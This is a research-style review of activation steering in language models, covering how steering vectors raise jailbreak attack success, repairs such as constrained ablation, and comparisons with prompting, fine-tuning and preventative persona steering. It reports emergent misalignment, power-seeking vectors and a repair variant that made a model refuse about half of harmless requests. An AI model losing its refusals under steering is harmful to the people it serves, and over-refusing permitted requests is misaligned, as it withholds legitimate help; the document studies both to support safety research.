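A simple repair is to include refusals of harmful requests in the examples used to build the vector. Xiong and colleagues paired 50 harmless requests with helpful openings and 50 harmful requests with refusals, then computed a new vector for Llama 3 8B. The attack success rate on plain harmful requests was 5% with the new vector, compared with 36% for the compliance vector in the same test and 4% without steering. Under the automated attack, the rates were 76% with the new vector, 93% with the compliance vector and 73% without steering.

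This result looks much better than that of the protective examples in the over-refusal experiment, but the mixed vector may have been safer because it did less. Out of 100 harmless requests, the model refused two without steering, one with the mixed vector and none with the compliance vector. These numbers are too small to show whether the mixed vector still reduced over-refusal.

### Removing the known refusal direction

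Another repair changes the finished vector. If it weakens safety because it points partly against refusal, a developer can remove that part. Li and colleagues tried this with the refusal direction from their similarity test, a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. They scaled it to length 1, written r here, and subtracted the part of the steering vector that lies along it:

v⊥ = v − (v·r)r

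Removing a steering vector's component along the refusal direction leaves a vector at right angles to that direction, so adding it should not affect refusal. In practice, the removal shrank the average change in attack success rate by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. The removed component therefore causes some of the damage, but most of the damage remained.

Li and colleagues give two reasons. Refusal probably depends on several directions, and the vector can still overlap with the others. Later layers also transform the activations nonlinearly, which can make what remains of the vector work against refusal again.

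*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* supports the first reason. It reports that even five directions together could not capture every kind of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-3B.

The removed part may also be small. If the cosine similarity between the vector and the refusal direction is −0.3, the vector keeps 95% of its length after the removal, along with anything harmful in the part that remains.

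### Learning which direction to remove

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, let an optimiser find the direction to remove. Their method, constrained ablation, starts from a random direction r of length 1. It removes r from the steering vector and stretches the result back to the original length:

v* = ‖v‖ × (v − (v·r)r) / ‖v − (v·r)r‖

The optimiser then adjusts r while the model's weights stay fixed. It solves this problem:

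minimise lost refusals, subject to lost effect ≤ ε₁ and new false refusals ≤ ε₂

The three quantities come from different prompts:

- **Lost refusals** compares the unsteered model with the repaired steering on harmful requests.
- **Lost effect** is the KL divergence between the repaired and original steering on prompts about the target behaviour. The limit ε₁ was 0.003 or 0.005 nats.
- **New false refusals** compares the repaired steering with the unsteered model on harmless requests that look harmful. The limit ε₂ was zero.

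To measure refusals, Li and Kasneci collected a short list R of tokens that are common in each model's refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". They used only the terms of the KL divergence that belong to these tokens:

D = Σ P(token) × ln(P(token)/Q(token)), summed over R

For lost refusals, P is the unsteered model and Q is the model with the repaired vector. They averaged D over the first four tokens of the unsteered model's answer, where a refusal usually appears. For false refusals, they swapped P and Q, so the measure rises when steering makes refusals more likely.

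**Example: scoring one refusal token**

Suppose the unsteered model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.8 at some point in a refusal. If steering lowers this to 0.5, the token contributes 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.38. If the repaired vector raises it to 0.9 instead, the contribution is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.09.

The score can be negative, so the optimiser gains by making the model refuse harmful requests more often than it did before steering.

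The optimiser combines the three goals into one quantity:

lost refusals + λ₁(lost effect − ε₁) + λ₂(new false refusals − ε₂)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ adjust automatically. Each weight rises when the repaired vector breaks the matching limit, so that goal counts for more in the optimisation, and falls when the vector is within the limit, so refusals count for more. Repairing one vector took 90 to 120 minutes on a single GPU.

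#### What "one direction" means here

Removing a single direction r from v can produce a very different vector. Because the method then restores the original length, a suitable r can turn v into any vector of that length less than 90 degrees away. To reach one such vector w, the optimiser only has to remove the part of v at right angles to w.

**Example: removing a direction and restoring the length**

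Suppose v = (3,4), which has length 5, and the optimiser returns r = (0,1). Removing the component of v along r leaves (3,0), and rescaling the result to length 5 gives (5,0). If the first number controls the target behaviour, the repaired vector pushes that behaviour by 5 instead of 3.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful and useful parts of a steering vector are largely separable. Their results show that a different vector can have most of the same effect with much less harm, which is what a developer needs. This does not prove that the original vector contained a distinct harmful part. The existence of such an alternative also explains how one learned direction can be enough for the repair even though refusal involves many directions.

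In tests, removing two, four or eight directions from Qwen2.5-7B's power-seeking vector gave no better overall balance than removing one. This is expected from the geometry, because once the vector's length is restored, any vector reached by removing several directions can also be reached by removing one. Differences between these versions must therefore come from the search or from noise.

### How well the repair works

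Li and Kasneci tested the method on vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness in three models. They measured the attack success rate on plain harmful requests and under six kinds of attack, three of which were not used in the optimisation. The table gives the average over all behaviours and tests at k = 1, then the worst case, both in percent.

| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
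|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 / 43.5 | 9.0 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 4.7 |
| Original vector | 35.0 / 63.5 | 26.8 / 59.5 | 12.5 / 51.2 |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 / 61.4 | 18.8 / 35.9 | 10.8 / 51.4 |
| Constrained ablation | 15.7 / 29.5 | 7.5 / 20.3 | 2.3 / 8.3 |

Removing the known refusal direction undid 45% of the average increase in Qwen2.5-14B, but only about 13% to 15% in the other two models. Constrained ablation undid 93% of the increase in Llama-3.1-8B and brought both Qwen models below their unsteered rates.

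Constrained ablation has two advantages over removing the known direction. It evaluates each candidate vector by the model's output, so it accounts for whatever the later layers do. It can also produce a vector that encourages refusal, whereas removal is meant only to produce a neutral one.

The results with negative steering suggest that the repair does more than remove the harmful part of the vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the repaired vectors lowered the average attack success rate by about 9 points at k = 1 and about 15 points at k = −1. Removal alone should have returned both rates to the unsteered level. Training used both signs and apparently produced vectors that strengthen refusal in either direction.

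The repair also helped against attacks outside the training data. In Qwen2.5-14B at k = 1.5, the original vectors raised the success rate of one such attack by 47.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for the repaired vectors.

#### What the repair costs

The repaired vectors kept most of the intended effect. A GPT model scored the behaviour in written answers from 0 to 10. Steering with the repaired vectors changed this score by 105% of the original change in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama-3.1-8B and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. Li and Kasneci suggest that values above 100% mean the harmful part had been working against the useful part. A simpler explanation may be that restoring the vector's length enlarges whatever remains, as in the example.

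The average for Qwen2.5-14B understates the loss with positive steering, where only about 75% of the effect remained. A stricter limit on lost effect might have avoided much of this loss. For this model's power-seeking vector, a limit of 0.001 kept 93% of the effect and still brought attack success below the unsteered rate. A limit of 0.01 kept only 40% of the effect and lowered attack success by just over one point more.

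Both limits matter. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B's corrigibility vector when Li and Kasneci dropped the limits. The figures are changes from the unsteered model, and the original vector raised attack success by about 18 points.

| Version | Attack success (points) | Behaviour score | False refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both limits | +1.6 | +1.75 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.50 | +13.2 |
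| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.34 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.15 | +50.4 |

Without either limit, the optimiser reduced attack success by making the model refuse about half of the harmless requests as well. A low attack success rate alone therefore does not show that a repair has worked.

The method does not repair other side effects. At k = 1, the original vectors lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the repaired vectors lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2.

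### Where the repair is untested

Li and Kasneci chose their three behaviours because they were the easiest to steer. They also repaired vectors for sycophancy, myopic reward and short answers, but only in Qwen2.5-7B. All three original vectors had raised the average attack success rate, by 4 to 11 points, and the repaired ones brought it below the unsteered level. The sycophancy result provides little evidence about whether repair keeps the intended effect, because the original vector had moved the behaviour score by only 0.05 points out of 10.

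Each vector seems to need its own repair. The directions learned for different behaviours had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of three of them from the sycophancy vector, the increase in attack success fell from 10.6 to 4.7 points. A repair made for the sycophancy vector itself lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate.

Changing the steering strength may also require a new repair. The optimiser trained at strengths of 0.5 or less, and the repair worked less well at much higher strengths. With Llama-3.1-8B's repaired corrigibility vector at k = 1.5, one attack still succeeded 12.5 points more often than without steering, compared with 47.2 points more often with the original vector.

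Larger models could be harder to repair. In one of the attack tests by Li and colleagues, the average change caused by steering grew from 3.3 points in a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to 17.9 points in one with 32 billion. In another test, the change peaked at 14 billion parameters, so it does not always grow with model size. Constrained ablation has no published results for models above 14 billion parameters.

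Li and Kasneci did not try to repair a vector against over-refusal, where the conflict with safety is most direct, but their results suggest that this would be difficult. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the three original vectors happened to reduce Llama-3.1-8B's false refusals by an average of 4.1 points at k = 1. After the repair, the reduction was only 0.6 points. The optimisation was not designed to preserve this improvement, but a developer could change that by including such questions among the prompts for the target behaviour. A fixed vector could then meet all the limits only if some direction in the activations still separates disguised harmful requests from harmless ones.

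## Steering compared with prompts, fine-tuning and steering during training

A developer can often change a behaviour by writing an instruction or fine-tuning the model instead of steering it. Another option is to apply the steering vector during fine-tuning and remove it before release. If a vector needs repair, steering is not clearly quicker than other ways of changing a model, because repairing one vector with constrained ablation takes longer than Stickland and colleagues needed to train their LoRA add-on.

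### What each control needs

The times in this table suit models of the size used in most of these experiments, and they leave out testing.

| Control | Access needed | Preparation | Separate setting per request | Extra computation | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text input | Minutes | Yes | The instruction's tokens | Delete the instruction |
| Steering vector | Activations | Minutes, plus any repair | Yes, including strength | Almost none | Set k to 0 |
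| LoRA add-on | Weights | About an hour or more | Yes | About 1% at rank 128 | Detach the add-on |
| Full fine-tuning | Weights | Hours or longer | No | None | Restore the old weights |
| Steering during fine-tuning | Weights and activations | As long as fine-tuning | No | None | Restore the old weights |

The compute needed at run time is rarely a good reason to choose one control over another. A 100-token instruction has to pass through the whole model, but a service can store the result and reuse it if every conversation starts with the same instruction.

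Training data is cheap too. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) had a language model write examples for less than $0.00006 each, so 144 examples of a behaviour would cost under a cent. More effort goes into finding a good setting and checking for side effects, which every control requires.

### Steering against prompts and fine-tuning

Many later comparisons build on the AxBench benchmark. It contains 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model has to work each concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Wu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, steering each at two layers. For the prompting test, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept.

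A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The score is zero if any of the three is zero, so a fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores zero. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the instructions for each concept and scored the method on the other half.

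| Method | Average score | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edits to activations) | 0.741 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.191 |

For steering, the difference in means scored about a quarter as high as prompting, although it was among the best methods for detecting the same concepts in text. Given one text that contains a concept and one that doesn't, it ranks the text with the concept higher about 94% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that a vector that identifies a behaviour well will also control it well.

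Prompting also gained more from a larger model. Averaged over the two sets of concepts for each model, its score rose from 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one, while the score for difference-in-means steering stayed at 0.24. If this continued at larger sizes, prompting would be even further ahead in leading deployed models, but two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

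The AxBench task suits prompting, because an instruction can name the concept and developers train chat models to follow instructions. Xenos and colleagues found that prompting was still best on AxBench, but their cleaned steering vectors beat it on truthfulness, personality traits and emotion in all three models they tested.

In Yang and colleagues' comparison on the smaller Gemma 2 model, LoRA fine-tuning performed much better than steering with the difference in means. LoRA raised concept expression by 1.08 on a two-point scale, more than three times as much as steering did. It reduced relevance by a similar amount (0.30) but reduced fluency only about a tenth as much (0.03).

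The prompt's wording mattered as well. A fixed template with the concept's name inserted raised expression less than an instruction written for each concept (0.77 against 0.96) and reduced relevance nearly three times as much. A developer should try several prompts before concluding that prompting has failed.

### Learning a vector from a prompt

A prompt also changes the model's activations, so a developer can measure those changes and train a steering method to copy them. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran the same answer through a model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering changes them equally at every token.

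Their method therefore varies the strength by token:

h′ = h + k × max(0, h·w + b) × z

Here z is a learned steering vector, and w and b are learned parameters that set how strongly the current token is steered. If h·w + b is negative, the token stays unchanged. The best version, A-PSR, steers every layer and is trained on answers in which the prompt worked.

A-PSR scored 0.871 on AxBench in the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 in the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. In the smaller model, the gain came with a noticeable loss of relevance. Varying the strength by token explains only part of the result, since a version that was also trained to copy the prompt at every layer but used the same strength at every token scored 0.783 and 1.053.

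Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three models towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, and compared the methods at the same level of coherence that prompting achieved. A-PSR expressed the traits slightly more strongly than prompting in two Llama models and much more strongly in Qwen2.5 7B, where it scored 83.9 out of 100 and prompting scored 71.6. Steering with a difference in means at one layer scored only 29 to 35 across the three models. These tests strengthened unwanted traits, so they don't show which method is best at removing them.

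These gains require a more complicated method. Yang and colleagues found that the difference in means kept much of its effect with only a few training examples, whereas A-PSR and LoRA needed more to approach their best results. A-PSR also needs a prompt that already works at least some of the time. When Yang and colleagues counted a wider range of side effects, A-PSR no longer had a clear advantage over prompting.

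#### Using steering and a prompt together

A developer can use steering and prompting together. Heyman and Vandeputte tested 12 kinds of formatting instruction, such as writing an answer in a given number of sections. For a version of their method that steers one layer, the table shows how often the model followed the instruction, then how coherence changed when they added steering to the prompt.

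| Model | Prompt | Steering | Both | Coherence: prompt → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 62.8% | 89.8% | 84.6 → 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8% | 54.9% | 83.2% | 88.6 → 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 62.7% | 85.5% | 81.5 → 75.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7% | 66.1% | 93.1% | 94.8 → 94.6 |

Combining steering with the prompt raised instruction following by 7 to 24 points. The gain was smallest in Gemma 2 9B, where the prompt already worked well, but coherence barely fell in that model. This is some of the best evidence for using steering alongside other controls. The tests covered formatting, which a script can check, and the result may not carry over to behaviours such as honesty.

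### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

A developer can also choose a vector from a sparse autoencoder's ready-made dictionary instead of building one from contrast pairs. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers call these directions features and try to label each one with a concept. To steer the model, the developer fixes a chosen feature at a high or low value.

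Anthropic made the idea widely known in 2024 with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration model that kept bringing its answers back to the Golden Gate Bridge. That year, Anthropic researchers also used features to reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researchers found unpredictable effects on other behaviours and a loss of coherence at extreme settings.

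The low AxBench score for these features may partly reflect poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features in Gemma 2 9B by matching them to the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. With topics from several of the sites, steering then scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench.

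Prompting also improved with the simpler topic labels, and it stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes steering less useful in production. They think it is more useful in research, where changing a feature can test whether its label is right.

#### An automatic tool on larger models

Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to a model's features. They used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, 14 requested behaviours and 171 MMLU questions. The models had to reason in writing before answering. A judge model gave each answer two scores out of 5, one for how well it showed the behaviour and one for coherence.

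Each cell gives the result for the smaller model, then the larger one.

| Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 / 3.09 | 4.57 / 4.95 | 64.1% / 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 / 3.11 | 4.62 / 4.95 | 66.2% / 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 / 3.57 | 2.24 / 3.89 | 46.3% / 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 / 3.33 | 2.52 / 4.41 | 52.9% / 79.0% |

Auto Steer seriously degraded both models' answers. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to formatting, because answers without the required tag counted as wrong, but those answers also tended to be incoherent.

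However, this comparison favours prompting, because the prompts hardly changed the behaviour and so were likely to have few side effects. They raised the behaviour score by 0.20 in the smaller model and by only 0.02 in the larger one, partly because answers to exam questions are already formal and analytical, which left little for several of the prompts to change. A fairer test would compare accuracy at the same behaviour score.

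The larger model also lost accuracy, though less than the smaller one. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar loss in Llama 3.3 70B, where one method of steering towards honesty lowered the MMLU score by 16 points. The method corrects tokens that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary, and many ordinary tokens also fell on that side. Steering towards compassion with the same method left the model's abilities largely intact.

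### Correcting a model that has learned bad behaviour

Fine-tuning can itself cause the failure a developer needs to correct. A model trained on harmful examples in one narrow subject may start behaving badly in unrelated ones, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) reports inducing this effect in Gemma 3 4B, which takes images and text, and compares two remedies.

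Researchers trained the model on 1,500 examples of racial stereotypes about faces, then asked it general questions about ordinary pictures. A judge model rated each answer's misalignment from 0 to 100, and they kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average score rose from 1.4 to 70.7.

- **Further fine-tuning** on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated subject lowered the score to 40.8.
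- **Steering** lowered it to 50.4 at best. The vector was the average difference in activations between the misaligned model and the original, and the researchers subtracted it at layer 20.

Fine-tuning was therefore the better remedy, though both methods left the model far worse than it had been. The steering result also depended heavily on the layer and strength. At a strength of 1.1, steering at layer 20 or layer 25 gave a score of about 55. At 1.7, the score improved to 50.4 for layer 20 but went back up to 69.1 for layer 25, probably because the answers had become less coherent.

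The comparison covers one small model and doesn't rank the remedies by their side effects. Computing the vector also requires the original model, and a developer who still has that model could return to it. Steering or further training is worthwhile only if the harmful fine-tuning also taught the model something the developer wants to keep.

### Steering during fine-tuning

A developer who expects training data to teach a model an unwanted trait can try to prevent the model from learning it. The best-known method uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 in work with Anthropic. A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations when it is prompted to show a character trait, such as sycophancy or hallucination, and when it is prompted to show the opposite.

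Ordinary steering subtracts the vector for an unwanted trait after training. Preventative steering instead adds the vector throughout fine-tuning and removes it before release. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the gap between the model's answers and the training examples. If the vector already supplies the trait, that gap is smaller, so fine-tuning should build less of the trait into the weights.

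**Example: a vector that takes the place of learning**

Suppose the strength of a trait is w + k, where w comes from the weights and k from the vector. The training examples show the trait at a strength of 3, and training reduces the error (w + k − 3)². The model starts at w = 0.

Without steering, training raises w to 3. With k = 3, the error is zero from the start, so w stays at 0 and the trait disappears when the developer removes the vector. With k = 2, training raises w to 1, so some of the trait remains.

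Subtracting 3 after ordinary training would also bring the trait to 0 in this example, but it would disturb the activations in every answer, along with anything else that depends on them. After preventative steering, the released model runs without a vector. Removing the vector is also a change from the training conditions, but it does little damage, probably because the model worked normally without the vector before fine-tuning.

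#### Learning new facts

Preventative steering could also stop the model from learning what the developer wants to teach. New facts are a hard test of this, because a true fact the model has never seen looks much like an invented one. Training a model to state such facts may therefore make it more likely to make things up.

In a follow-up to the persona vector work, researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each written as 20 different question-answer pairs. They then used either kind of steering at all layers to bring hallucination back to its level before this training.

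| Version | Steering strength | Correct on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 93% |
| Steering after training | 2.0 | 37% |
| Steering during training | 1.25 | 79% |

Steering after training removed nearly two thirds of what the model had gained and substantially lowered its MMLU score. Steering during training reduced the gain by about a sixth and largely preserved the MMLU score.

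The researchers also tried preventative steering with harmless medical data, which doesn't teach the traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their low starting levels to about zero, and MMLU hardly changed. The simple example predicts this, because when the trait isn't in the data, training has to lower w to cancel the vector. A developer could use the method as a precaution, but it may push a trait below the level they want.

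#### Effects on refusal

A stable MMLU score does not show that a method is safe. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination while steering them at strengths from 0 to 3. Changing the strength moved MMLU scores by at most 2.1 points, but it sometimes had a far larger effect on the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

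| Model and trait | Attack success, k = 0 → 3 | Trait remaining at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, hallucination | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, hallucination | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, sycophancy | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, sycophancy | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

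The hallucination vector did far more to restore refusals than to prevent hallucination. Tang and colleagues point out that training on the hallucination data had probably damaged refusal. At a steering strength of 0, Llama 3.1 8B had an attack success rate of 61% after training on that data, compared with 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Much of the improvement in refusals may therefore come from preventing this damage.

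With sycophancy, the safety tests gave different results. In Qwen2.5 14B, attack success on HarmBench ended where it started, but compliance with unsafe requests from XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise. The XSTest increase is harder to dismiss as noise, and a developer who ran only HarmBench would have missed it.

The traits also remained much stronger than in the experiment with new facts. One likely reason is that Tang and colleagues steered a single layer. Their data was also designed to produce the trait, and raised it to between 89% and 100% without steering. The best steering strength varies. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that a strength of 5 worked better than 1 when steering one layer during training.

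#### Doing the same with a prompt

A developer who can fine-tune a model but can't access its activations can use an instruction instead of a steering vector. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding an instruction to the training examples to show the unwanted trait, then leaving it out when the model is in use. Because the instruction already accounts for the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it as a general habit. A separate 2025 paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, reports that the technique prevents emergent misalignment.

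Either version can protect a model only from a trait the developer expects. If a model already in use fails, neither version can correct it until the developer trains and releases an update, so the developer would still need ordinary steering or a prompt in the meantime.

### Where steering has an advantage

Steering is most attractive when a developer needs a temporary correction quickly and a prompt has not worked. The developer can apply a steering vector until a fine-tuned replacement is ready. This is reasonable despite the known side effects of steering, because users are exposed to them only briefly.

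Steering also offers finer control over strength than prompting. A developer can raise the steering strength by a tenth, but a prompt has to describe the change in words, such as "slightly" more caution. In Gulati and Raval's experiment, steering at layer 20 gradually lowered the misalignment score as the strength rose, and a strength of −0.5 raised the score to 79.2. Yang and colleagues regard adjustable strength as the main advantage of steering because it allows stronger effects than a prompt can give, but these come with more side effects.

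A third advantage is that a user can't cancel a vector by typing a new instruction, as they sometimes can with a system prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte cite this weakness of prompts as one reason for interest in steering. A steered model isn't necessarily hard to attack, though, because a vector for compliance or even for a text format can weaken refusal.

### Use in products and in safety research

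Steering is available to people who run open models. Goodfire offered Auto Steer through its developer tools. In May 2026 the programmer antirez built steering into DwarfStar 4, which runs the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash on a user's own computer. The first steering example in DwarfStar 4 made answers more or less wordy, which a prompt can also do.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash Means LLM Steering Is Interesting Again* (2026) that steering had seen little use for practical reasons. Most customers access models through a service that does not expose the activations. Large developers have full access, but they can train the model to behave as they want. For simple changes, both groups can write a prompt.

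Goedecke has the impression that Anthropic works on steering mainly for interpretability and safety, and trains its models when it wants to change their behaviour. He writes as an outsider, so this is weak evidence about what any developer does internally. But research and product use do have different requirements, because a researcher can accept worse answers from a steered model if the experiment shows what a feature does, while a customer has to rely on those answers.

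Goedecke thinks steering would be most useful for qualities that prompts can't produce, such as greater intelligence or knowledge of a large body of code. He doubts that a vector could supply either, because a change that complex might amount to retraining the model. The successes so far mostly involve traits, styles and formats that a developer can also describe in a prompt.
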